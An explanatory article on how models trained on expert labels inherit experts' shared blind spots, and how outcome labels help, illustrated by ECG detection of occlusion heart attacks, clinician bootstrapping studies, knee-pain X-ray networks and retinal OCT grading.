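# Learning the truth from expert labels when the experts share the same mistakes

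## The truth, the expert's judgement and the recorded label

A patient with a completely blocked coronary artery needs it reopened at once. Hospitals decide who gets this emergency treatment largely by looking for one pattern, ST elevation, on the electrocardiogram (ECG). *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Kadir, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the standard ST-elevation criteria catch only 35–44% of these blockages, so doctors who follow them send many patients with missed blockages for a non-urgent procedure.

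Cases like this matter for machine learning because much of it relies on expert opinion. In supervised learning, engineers gather past cases, attach an answer (the label) to each, and fit a model that predicts the answer from the description of the case. Establishing the true answer for thousands of cases is often too expensive, so the engineers pay experts for their judgement instead. A model fitted to cardiologists' readings would reproduce their skill with ST elevation, but also their habit of missing blocked arteries that do not produce it. The problem is how to learn the skill without the habit when nearly all the experts get the same cases wrong.

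The cardiac blind spot is not in doubt, but its size is not settled. Kadir and colleagues cite pooled data from over 40,000 patients whose heart attacks lacked ST elevation. About 25% of them had a totally blocked artery, and those patients died at twice the rate of the rest. A second meta-analysis, cited in *Prevalence and Early Left Ventricular Outcomes of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, covered nearly 61,000 patients and put the share at 34%. The review *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* cautions that most of this evidence is observational and that the figures depend on when the angiogram is done and how a blockage is defined.

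### Truth, judgement and record

The case description $X$ is everything that both the expert and the model see, here the ECG trace. The true target $Y$ is the fact the model is meant to predict. It is 1 if the artery is blocked and 0 if not. The expert label $H$ records what the expert judged. It is 1 if the cardiologist called the artery blocked and 0 if not. An angiogram, which images the arteries directly, would instead supply an outcome label, which records the result of a better measurement rather than an expert's judgement.

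$X$ may not fully determine $Y$. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines the true relationship as a probability distribution of $Y$ given $X$, separate from any model and from any flaw in the recorded data. Any uncertainty that remains under that distribution is not due to a mistake. In the cohort that Kadir and colleagues studied, 29 of the 98 patients with a blocked artery had an ECG classified as normal. Those traces may hold no sign of the blockage, in which case no reader could do better from the trace alone. Or they may hold a subtle sign that the study's four coarse ECG categories could not register. A model could learn something the experts missed only in the second case.

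Experts' errors can be random or systematic. Random errors vary from case to case and from rater to rater, so they average out, while systematic errors recur on the same kind of case and remain after averaging. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use a finer division from psychometrics. They write a label as the true value plus an error, and split the error into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. If a tired annotator marks a true claim as false on one pass and as true on the next, the error is due to the occasion. If an annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time, the error is due to the annotator.

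An annotator's stable quirk causes systematic error if that annotator labels the whole dataset, but close to random error if a hundred people with different quirks share the work. Hiring more people doesn't reduce the part of the error that comes from the item itself. Chew and colleagues treat this part mainly as difficulty or ambiguity, which fits a blurred image or a sentence with two readings, but fits less well when experts find the case easy. For example, cardiologists can agree quickly and confidently that a trace shows no ST elevation. A blind spot is a recognisable kind of case on which most members of a profession make the same systematic error, and to those members the shared error may look like consensus.

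The recorded label can also differ from what the experts judged. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looks at GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with 28 emotion categories. The researchers who built it kept a tag only if at least two annotators had chosen it. For one comment, five annotators gave five different answers, and the only tag kept was "approval", which only two of them had picked. A language model trained on the remaining tags matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski doubts that this amounts to understanding emotion, and thinks that at best the model had learned the researchers' rule for combining votes. $H$ therefore has to mean the recorded label, after the rule for combining opinions has been applied.

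### What a model learns from expert labels

Training with squared loss means choosing the function $f$ that makes the average of $(H - f(X))^2$ as small as possible. Take all the cases that share one description $x$, and suppose the model gives each of them the number $c$. The expected loss on those cases is

$$E[(H-c)^2 \mid X=x] = \mathrm{Var}(H \mid X=x) + \big(E[H \mid X=x] - c\big)^2 .$$

No choice of $c$ changes the first term. The second vanishes when $c$ equals the average label. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, then, training arrives at $E[H \mid X]$, the average opinion of the experts on cases that look like $X$. Adding and subtracting the truth gives

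$$E[H \mid X] = E[Y \mid X] + b(X), \qquad b(X) = E[H - Y \mid X].$$

The term $b(X)$ is the experts' average error on cases with description $X$. This is an identity, so it holds for any experts and any task. The only open question is how large $b(X)$ is for each description $X$.

More data helps with the noise. If $n$ labelled cases share the description $x$, their average label misses the true rate $E[Y \mid X=x]$ by an expected squared distance of

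$$b(x)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H \mid X=x)}{n}.$$

As $n$ grows, the second term goes to zero and the first does not change. The argument is not limited to squared loss. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Transcendence* that cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, leads an ideal learner to the average of the experts' answer distributions. The argument also applies to the reward models that companies train on human preferences to steer chatbots. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such a model can largely tolerate random noise but is likely to learn a shift that raters share, since a reward model that fitted the raters' choices exactly would reproduce the shift in full.

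Without further assumptions, $b(X)$ cannot be determined from the labels. Suppose that in one hospital two thirds of patients with a certain pattern are ill, but the experts call only 5% of patients with that pattern ill. In another hospital, 5% of such patients are ill and the experts' rate is exactly right. Both hospitals produce the same descriptions with the same labels in the same proportions, so more records would not help to tell them apart. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. From descriptions and expert labels alone, the sum $E[Y \mid X] + b(X)$ is identifiable, but its two parts are not. Every remedy therefore requires either a different kind of data or an assumption about how experts err.

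### Ten thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 people are ill. Of these, 800 look typical, and the other 200 share an unusual pattern with 100 healthy people. Each expert recognises a typical ill case 90% of the time and calls a case with the unusual pattern ill 5% of the time, whether or not the person is ill. For simplicity, we assume the remaining 8,900 healthy people look healthy and every expert calls them healthy.

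For the unusual pattern, the true rate of illness is 200 out of 300, or about 0.67. The average label is 0.05, so the bias is $b = -0.62$. Noise adds about 0.005 to the expected squared error with ten labelled cases and about 0.00005 with a thousand, while the bias adds 0.38 either way.

For the typical cases the true rate is 1 and the average label is 0.9, so $b = -0.1$. The experts' slips on these cases are random, but they still pull the average towards the middle, because with a yes-or-no label a slip on an ill person can only turn a yes into a no. Rounding corrects the 0.9 to 1, but it makes the 0.05 worse because 0.05 is on the wrong side of one half.

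Taking a vote is a form of rounding. If five experts judge each case independently, a majority recognises a typical ill case with probability

$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9)^4(0.1) + 10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 \approx 0.991,$$

and the same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.9 (and 0.95 in place of 0.1) gives about 0.001 for the unusual pattern. A model trained on single experts' labels, which calls a case ill when its prediction exceeds one half, goes all the way: it flags every typical case and no unusual one.

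| Ill people found | One expert | Majority of five | Model trained on single experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (800) | 720 | 793 | 800 |
| Unusual pattern (200) | 10 | 0 (0.2 on average) | 0 |
| All (1,000) | 730 | 793 | 800 |

The bottom row shows that, on average, pooling opinions works and machine learning works better still. It doesn't show that the number of unusual cases found has dropped from ten to none. The error has also become harder to notice because the vote is now almost unanimous, so an administrator who took disagreement among experts as a warning sign would find hardly any.

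A single expert doesn't find the ten through insight, either. The expert also calls 5% of the healthy people with the pattern ill, so those verdicts don't separate the ill from the healthy within that group. But the average label for people with the pattern is 0.05, against zero for people who look healthy, so someone who trained on individual labels could catch the whole group by lowering the cut-off far enough. Voting before training makes that difference about fifty times smaller. In practice, experts also raise false alarms about ordinary healthy people, which could hide the difference.

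### Models that beat the experts they copy

The last column of the table has a long history in psychology. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted to a clinician's judgements, without using the true answers, could be more accurate than the clinician. His data came from the psychologist Paul Meehl and covered 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and a profile of eleven scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated every profile on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted their ratings from the eleven scores, then compared the ratings and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses.

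The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .28 on average, and the models of the psychologists at .31. The improvement was small but consistent, and 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologist they were based on. Fitting and testing on the same patients doesn't explain the result, because models built on one tenth of the profiles still did better in 72% of the comparisons on the other nine tenths.

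An equation from the study of judgement shows where it comes from. If $r_a$ is the correlation between a judge's ratings and the truth, then

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth from the scores, and $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it measures how closely the judge's weighting of the scores matches the one that best predicts the truth. $C$ measures valid judgement that a linear formula cannot express. Replacing judges with their own linear models sets $R_s$ to 1 and removes the second term, which leaves $G R_e$. For Goldberg's average psychologist, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08, so the model gained more accuracy from perfect consistency than it lost by leaving out the nonlinear judgement.

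Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists into one composite judge, which reached .35. The model of the composite reached only .33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency ($R_s$ was now .89) and left little for a formula to remove. But $G$ had risen only from .68 to .72. The best linear formula for the true diagnosis reached .46, and the gap between .33 and .46 reflects weights that the group as a whole had wrong, which neither modelling nor averaging corrected. Five years earlier Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, had predicted that if the judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, "the simulation method will also use a less-than-optimal strategy".

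The study scored the 29 psychologists against psychiatric diagnoses, which are also expert judgements, though based on fuller information. It therefore could not detect any mistake that the psychologists shared with the diagnosing psychiatrists, and would have counted it as a correct answer.

Goldberg thought the model extracts a sound policy from erratic behaviour. Robyn Dawes came to doubt that the policy explained the model's success. He challenged the idea bluntly in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), and seven years later *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reported results from five studies. For each study, he and Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 linear models with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight in advance so that every score counted in the sensible direction. The entries are correlations with the true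 values.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

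Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than both in every row. On this evidence, the judges' sense of how much each score matters added no accuracy. According to Dawes, the judges contributed by knowing which variables to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but the features they coded from the same slides did predict survival when weighted by a regression on actual survival times.

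The table shows that wrong weights do little harm as long as the signs are right. A blind spot is more worrying because it is more like a wrong sign or a missing cue. The profession treats a pattern as harmless when two thirds of the people with it are ill, and each of ten thousand random draws of the weights would repeat that mistake.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) pooled 35 studies in which judges worked without feedback and found that models of judges beat the judges overall. They found no clear evidence that it mattered whether the judges were experts or novices. Some individual studies found the opposite. When ten clinicians estimated IQ from summaries of Rorschach inkblot tests, their models' correlations were lower than their own by .14 and .17. Another apparent exception depended on how the models were fitted. Forty-three loan officers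 who picked out future bankruptcies were right 74% of the time, against 72% for their models, but when Goldberg rescaled the skewed financial ratios before fitting, 72% of the models beat their officers. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict what bail judges would decide and concluded that the judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal, which is the sort of error a model of a judge can remove.

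The same thing happens in modern generative models. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games between players below a rating ceiling. With ceilings of 1000 and 1300, the models played at around 1500, but only at low "temperature", a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most probable move. Sampling moves in proportion to their learned probabilities reproduces the average of the players, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this average cannot outscore the best of them. Choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote, in which blunders that differ from player to player are outvoted. A model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players, probably because stronger players' moves differ less, which leaves less disagreement for a vote to resolve.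 A measurement of how varied the moves were supports this explanation.

When a question has many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if most experts are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts in a fictional world, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and believed random falsehoods about the rest. A small language model trained on text from 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Only about a fifth of the experts knew the answer to any given question, but the others' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common. A blind spot removes this advantage, because the wrong votes all go to the same answer. Abreu and colleagues note that people who are not experts on a topic often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote is not always reliable.

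### Simulated readers with biases

In *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023) compared how a neural network responds to random and systematic label errors, with everything else held equal. They used chest X-rays of children, some with pneumonia and some without, took the dataset's own labels as the truth, and corrupted them on purpose. For random error, they flipped 5–25% of the labels in both classes. For systematic error, they flipped labels in one direction only, calling 10–50% of the normal images pneumonia or 10–50% of the pneumonia images normal, which again made 5–25% of all labels wrong. They trained a standard image network on 1,000 images, five times for each setting, and tested it on 624 images with the original labels.

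They measured the network's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image above a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC fell by up to 14 percentage points as the errors grew. A second version of the network was trained with an added penalty for giving different answers to two randomly flipped copies of the same image, which discourages it from memorising individual wrong labels. Its AUC was between 75% and 84%, compared with 65–79% for the plain version.

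The plain network lost about half a point of AUC for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, whether the errors were false positives, false negatives or a mixture, and the slopes did not differ significantly ($p = 0.74$). With the penalty, false positives still did measurable harm and random errors did hardly any, but that difference was not significant either ($p = 0.18$). With five runs per setting, the comparison would miss a modest effect.

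It would be a mistake to conclude that systematic error is no worse than noise. The simulated readers leaned in one direction, but Hibi and colleagues chose the images they got wrong at random. If a fraction $\rho$ of pneumonia labels flips to normal regardless of what the image looks like, then

$$E[H \mid X] = (1-\rho)\,E[Y \mid X].$$

Every image's score shrinks by the same factor, so the images stay in the same order, and with unlimited training images the AUC would not fall. It fell because the small training set let the network overfit to wrong labels. Hibi and colleagues also attribute the losses mainly to overfitting. A penalty on memorising is a good way to reduce it.

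If the simulated readers had missed pneumonia in one recognisable kind of image, such as those where it sat behind the heart, those images would have dropped in the ranking together, and a smoother network would have learned the readers' mistake more faithfully. Hibi and colleagues did not simulate this, but they write that when all readers share a bias, training will appear to succeed and correcting the labels will be "near impossible". They advise testing the model on data from elsewhere, which helps only if the labels there do not come from readers with the same bias.

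## Training on what happened instead of what experts said

One way to keep the experts' shared mistakes out of a model is to train it on outcome labels. These record what happened or what a better measurement showed, so the model has no expert opinion to copy.

Outcome labels have three main sources. The affected person can report the outcome, as when a patient says how much their knee hurts, which a radiologist can only guess from an X-ray. A better instrument can measure it, as when a patient whose doctor had only an ECG gets an angiogram. Or a later event can reveal it, as when a borrower defaults or a player wins the game.

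Write $O$ for the outcome label. Training on $O$ instead of $H$ leads, by the same argument as before, to

$$E[O \mid X] = E[Y \mid X] + E[O - Y \mid X].$$

Training on outcomes removes the experts' bias $b(X)$, but outcome labels have their own errors. Patients describe the same pain differently, and a blocked artery can reopen before the angiogram. Outcome labels are an improvement as long as their errors are small on the cases the experts get wrong.

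### When an outcome label removes a blind spot

In the example of ten thousand patients, 300 people shared an unusual pattern and 200 of them were ill, but the average expert label for the pattern was 0.05. A model trained on correct outcome labels would learn the true rate of 0.67. With a cut-off of one half, it would flag all 300 people, finding the 200 who were ill but also raising 100 false alarms. It wouldn't need much data, because about 32 labelled people with the pattern are enough to put an observed rate of 0.67 two standard errors above one half. A random sample of about 1,100 patients would contain that many on average, since 3% of the population has the pattern.

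This works only if the input contains the signal the experts missed. Suppose the data did not record the unusual pattern, so these 300 people looked exactly like the 8,900 healthy ones. The model would give all 9,200 the same risk of 200/9,200, or about 2%, and no cut-off could separate the ill from the healthy. Better labels can't fix that, so the model would need a richer input, such as a blood test.

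The outcome also must not depend on the expert's opinion. A diagnosis in a hospital's records does depend on it, because a doctor wrote it, often after reading the same ECG that the model will see. Marchetta, Granata and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, warn that models trained to reproduce diagnostic codes may inherit the ambiguities of those codes. They prefer a model that predicts heart attacks in which the artery needed reopening. This target is closer to the decision that matters, but doctors also choose whose artery to reopen, so the treatment record can still reflect their opinion.

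Finally, the data must include the cases that experts missed, with their true outcomes. Those outcomes won't be recorded if hospitals test patients only when experts already suspect disease.

### Knee pain that the radiologists' grade leaves unexplained

Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than white patients do, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that the grade misses some of the damage. Which explanation is right affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy act on the knee, while psychosocial support addresses factors outside it. There was some reason to doubt the grade, since its developers worked decades ago with white British patients.

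In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested the two explanations with outcome labels. They used a public dataset of 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each of its 36,369 observations covered one knee at one visit and included an X-ray, the radiologists' grade from 0 to 4, and a pain score from 0 (worst) to 100, based on the patient's answers about activities such as straightening the knee. The researchers trained a neural network on the X-rays to predict the patient's pain score instead of the radiologists' grade.

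They didn't throw the radiologists' work away. The network also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists score, such as bone spurs. For each training example it minimised

$$(P - \hat P)^2 + \lambda \sum_j (C_j - \hat C_j)^2,$$

where $P$ is the reported pain, $C_j$ is the $j$-th radiological feature and the hats mark predictions. The second term encouraged the network to represent the things that radiologists know to look for. But the researchers chose $\lambda$ and the other settings by how well the network predicted pain. The expert labels helped it learn without deciding what counted as a right answer.

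The researchers evaluated the network on 1,295 patients set aside for testing. Its score explained 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. In a regression that included both, the network's score still predicted pain, but the grade added nothing detectable ($p = 0.20$).

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. To see how much of this gap each measure of severity accounted for, the researchers regressed pain on race and severity together. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. They did the same for income and education.

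| Gap in reported pain | Unadjusted gap (points) | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 43% runs from 33% to 56%. The network learned more than a finer version of the grade. When the researchers sorted its scores into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bins matched the grades only 49% of the time, and the bins still explained 15% of the variance in pain. The problem also appeared with MRI scans. For the 22% of observations that included one, the radiologists' summary MRI scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap, while the network, using the X-ray alone, accounted for 52%.

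The choice of measure could change who gets an operation. The researchers simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to patients with both severe pain and severe disease. When they replaced the grade with the network's score and kept the number of knees counted as severely diseased the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this part speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide.

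### What else a network can read from a knee X-ray

A network trained on outcomes will use anything in the image that correlates with the outcome, even if it has nothing to do with the knee. In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks of the same type on X-rays from the same public dataset to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks beat chance, with an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although a knee holds no information about either. Hill and colleagues attribute this to variables that correlate with diet and are detectable in the image, such as the patient's sex and race and the clinic that took the X-ray.

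These variables also correlate with pain, and race is the most problematic here. If the network could recognise X-rays of Black patients and predicted more pain for them, its score would account for part of the racial gap in pain even though the network had detected no damage.

The knee researchers had anticipated this kind of objection and ran several checks. In a regression of pain on the network's score, the coefficient was 0.94, and it fell only to 0.83 when they adjusted for race, income and education, and to 0.77 when they adjusted instead for the clinic, age, sex, body mass index and other variables. The score predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. When they trained the network on four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, it explained 13% of the variance on average, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7%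 for the grade. They also masked small regions of the X-rays one at a time and found that the network relied mainly on the joint and its surroundings.

So the network didn't rely on shortcuts alone, but the checks don't show how much of the 43% comes from damage to the knee. Accuracy within each group is weak evidence about the difference between the groups' averages. A network could rank the knees correctly within each group and still add a few points of pain to every X-ray it recognised as a Black patient's.

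In another experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients in the training data, so it had no way to learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

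The researchers attribute the difference to diversity in the training data. If some kind of damage is common in Black patients and rare in others, a network trained without Black patients can't learn to recognise it. But a network that had learned to recognise race would produce the same difference. The fifth of the gap is therefore better supported than the rest, though even that could partly reflect variables such as weight.

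The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used, but there is some evidence that they are physical. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. A worse score also predicted that the radiologists' grade would get worse, although only by 0.07 standard deviations.

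### Blocked arteries without ST elevation

For blocked coronary arteries, an angiogram is a more direct outcome label than a questionnaire about pain. The ST-elevation rule comes from trials of clot-dissolving drugs, not from angiograms. According to *From STEMI to occlusion MI*, those trials used rudimentary ECG analysis and confirmed heart attacks with a blood test. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* adds that the criteria were not designed to detect blockages that don't raise the ST segment.

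Several groups have since trained models to detect the blockage itself. Many recent studies test Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the Slovak company Powerful Medical. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* reports that the network's developers used 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients. The network takes a standard ECG and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as a blockage. Marchetta and colleagues report that it found about 81% of the blockages in the developers' international evaluation, while the ST-elevation rule found 33%.

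The largest test in ordinary emergency patients gave lower figures for both. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,511 patients who came to five hospitals with chest pain, of whom 467 (1.9%) had a blocked artery. The comparison included the diagnosis printed by a standard ECG program and an extended rule that adds other patterns specialists already associate with blockages.

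| Method | Blockages found | Patients without a blockage correctly cleared | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-elevation rule | 23% | 98% | 17% |
| Standard ECG program | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| Extended rule | 41% | 95% | 14% |
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% |

The model found 243 patients with blockages and raised 237 false alarms, while the ST-elevation rule found 107 and raised 504 false alarms. The study left out many patients with obvious ST elevation whom ambulances had already taken straight to treatment. This probably explains why both methods did worse than in the international evaluation.

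The model found 143 (40%) of the 360 blockages that the rule missed, so training on outcomes shrank the blind spot but didn't remove it. Some of the remaining 217 patients may have had no sign of a blockage on their first ECG, in which case no labels would have helped.

The model was also compared with a rule, which software applied by measuring the ST segments, and no doctor read the ECGs. A doctor can repeat the ECG, ask about symptoms and look for known exceptions. The extended rule, which includes some of these exceptions, raised detection from 23% to 41%, though with many more false alarms. Part of the model's advantage over the ST-elevation rule therefore reflects things that specialists already knew but the rule left out.

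Marchetta and colleagues describe a test in which 95 physicians and the model read the same 18 difficult ECGs. The physicians were right about 66% of the time and the model 89%. But half of the ECGs came from patients with blockages, a far higher share than in practice, and the physicians had none of the usual information about the patients.

Other recent studies began with patients whom doctors already suspected of having a blockage. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* (Granata, Russo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a US study from October 2025 of 1,032 patients for whom doctors had called an emergency. The model identified 92% of the true cases, compared with 71% for the usual reading of the ECG. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) examines 304 emergency alerts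 in Houston, of which 118 were false alarms. The model rejected 86 of these and found 89% of the real blockages, compared with 68% for the ST-elevation rule.

*Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (Hellerman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at patients who did not meet the rule. Emergency doctors at a New York hospital had suspected blockages in 363 such patients, and 74 had one. The model flagged 49 of the 74 with high confidence, along with 19 of the other 289. This is good evidence that the ECG often carries a signal that the rule misses. We can't learn from it about blockages that the doctors never suspected, because those patients didn't enter the study. The studies of emergency alerts have the same limitation.

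Some of the model's mistakes resemble the rule's. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 2,523 patients whom doctors had sent for emergency angiography. The model flagged 94% of the heart attacks in which the angiogram showed a responsible artery. It also flagged 78% of patients with takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart that can produce ST elevation without a blockage.

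### Who decided that an artery was blocked

Sharkey and colleagues give the definition behind the model's training labels. A case counted as a blockage if the angiogram showed an acute lesion responsible for the heart attack and blood flow past it was absent or reduced. It also counted if flow was normal but the patient had a very high peak level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The troponin criterion makes sense because an artery that was closed during the ECG can reopen before the angiogram. Sharkey and colleagues tested the eOMI v1 version of the model, while the Swedish and Houston studies used aOMI v1, so the definition may not be exactly the same for both.

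These labels still involve expert judgement. A cardiologist decides which narrowing caused the heart attack, whether it is recent and how well blood flows past it. But the cardiologist judges this from images of the artery, so the labels can correct a blind spot in ECG reading as long as the ECG doesn't influence what the cardiologist sees in the images.

The Swedish study protected this independence fairly well. The national angiography register already listed 252 of the 467 blockages as complete occlusions. Most of the others met a rule based on troponin and a treated narrowing, or came from a review of the angiograms by doctors who could not see the ECGs. The reviewers finished before anyone ran the model. They did consult the ECG for 22 patients who had died within three days without an angiogram, and classified 15 of them as blockages. Those 15 are 3% of the blockages, too few to explain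 the difference between 23% and 52%. A larger worry is that only a tenth of the 24,511 patients had an angiogram, so some blockages may have gone unrecorded.

In Houston, the cardiologist who settled unclear cases could see the ECG but not the model's answer. In the study by Sharkey and colleagues, the cardiologist who performed each procedure also identified the responsible artery. A cardiologist who has just seen a striking ECG may look harder for a lesion, which would make any method that responds to striking ECGs look more accurate.

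Public and charitable funders paid for the Swedish study, and Powerful Medical contributed no money. However, the company ran the model on the ECGs, without access to the diagnoses, and three of the nine authors, who helped design the study and interpret the results, own shares in it. A grant from the American College of Cardiology Foundation paid for the study by Sharkey and colleagues. The co-authors include a founder of the company and two consultants with stock options. In Houston, the company again supplied the model's readings without seeing the clinical results. These ties do not invalidate the results, but the evidence would be stronger with more tests by people who have no stake in the product.

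### The case for keeping the rule

Finding more blockages is useful only if it leads to better treatment, and so far no trial has shown that it does. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* reviews four randomised trials of earlier angiography in patients without ST elevation. Some found fewer repeat heart attacks or less recurrent ischaemia, but none found a clear reduction in deaths. The trials did not select patients with blocked arteries, which weakens them as evidence against the new approach. If only a minority had blockages, a benefit to them could have been too diluted to show in the average result.

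A stronger argument is that doctors may already find many of these patients by other means. *Occlusion myocardial infarction in type I NSTEMI* (Kirsten, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) followed 801 patients who had heart attacks without ST elevation. The researchers classed about 31% as having a blockage. These patients more often had persistent chest pain and fast-rising troponin, and they reached angiography after a median of 7.2 hours, compared with 19.6 hours for the rest. Over five years, the two groups died at similar rates (adjusted hazard ratio 1.13). Kirsten and colleagues think the earlier treatment is the likely reason.

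That result is hard to reconcile with the pooled data, in which patients with missed blockages died at twice the rate of the others. The discrepancy may be partly because Kirsten and colleagues included only patients who had an angiogram. Their estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.63, so a substantially higher death rate remains possible. Even if patients with blockages do no worse than patients without them, they might do better if treated within the first two hours.

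Supporters of the rule also point out that it is simple, hospitals everywhere know how to act on it, and cardiologists have not agreed on what should count as a blockage instead. Kirsten and colleagues included arteries with partial flow if they were severely narrowed and troponin reached 500 ng/L, whereas the Swedish study used a threshold of 1,000 for many of its cases. Such choices change a model's measured accuracy. A blocked artery is also only a stand-in for whether immediate treatment would help, which is what a doctor wants to know.

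False alarms are also a concern, because each one can lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure and occupy an emergency team. In the Swedish data, the model raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the rule. This partly eases the concern, but hospitals might not use the model on its own.

DIFOCCULT-3, a trial of 6,007 patients in Turkey, tests a broader approach that looks for blockages using clinical judgement, AI-assisted ECG reading and bedside ultrasound. The trial assigned cardiologists to either this approach or the existing rule, and patients received whichever one the team on duty followed. According to Granata and colleagues, the main outcome combines deaths and hospital readmissions over one year, and results are due in 2026.

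The trial has reported on diagnosis in Aslanger and Aggul's *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (March 2026), which gives figures for the 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation. The new approach detected 63.7% of the blockages, while the guidelines' extra criteria for high-risk patients detected 7.1% in the other arm. But the new approach correctly cleared only 79.9% of the patients without a blockage, compared with 96.4% in the other arm. These figures are provisional, as some of the counts in the abstract don't match its percentages. The trial's main result is still missing. In September 2026, *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* still called the effect on patients the key unanswered question. It recommends adding the search for blockages to the existing rule rather than replacing the rule, which seems right until the trial reports on deaths and readmissions.

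### Two cases with cleaner outcomes

Diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, which threatens sight. Screening programmes photograph the retina, but a flat photograph doesn't show thickness, so doctors infer swelling from signs such as fatty deposits. An optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan measures the thickness directly. In *Predicting Optical Coherence Tomography-Derived Diabetic Macular Edema Grades from Fundus Photographs Using Deep Learning*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs with labels taken from OCT scans. The network found 85% of the swollen retinas and correctly cleared 80% of the others. Retinal specialists who looked at the same photographs found 82–85% of the swollen retinas, but correctly cleared only 45–50% of the others.

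The specialists all tended to raise too many false alarms, and training on OCT labels corrected this without reducing sensitivity. The OCT label is also cleaner than the one for blocked arteries, because nobody has to judge which lesion caused the problem and a swollen retina is unlikely to return to normal between the photograph and the scan.

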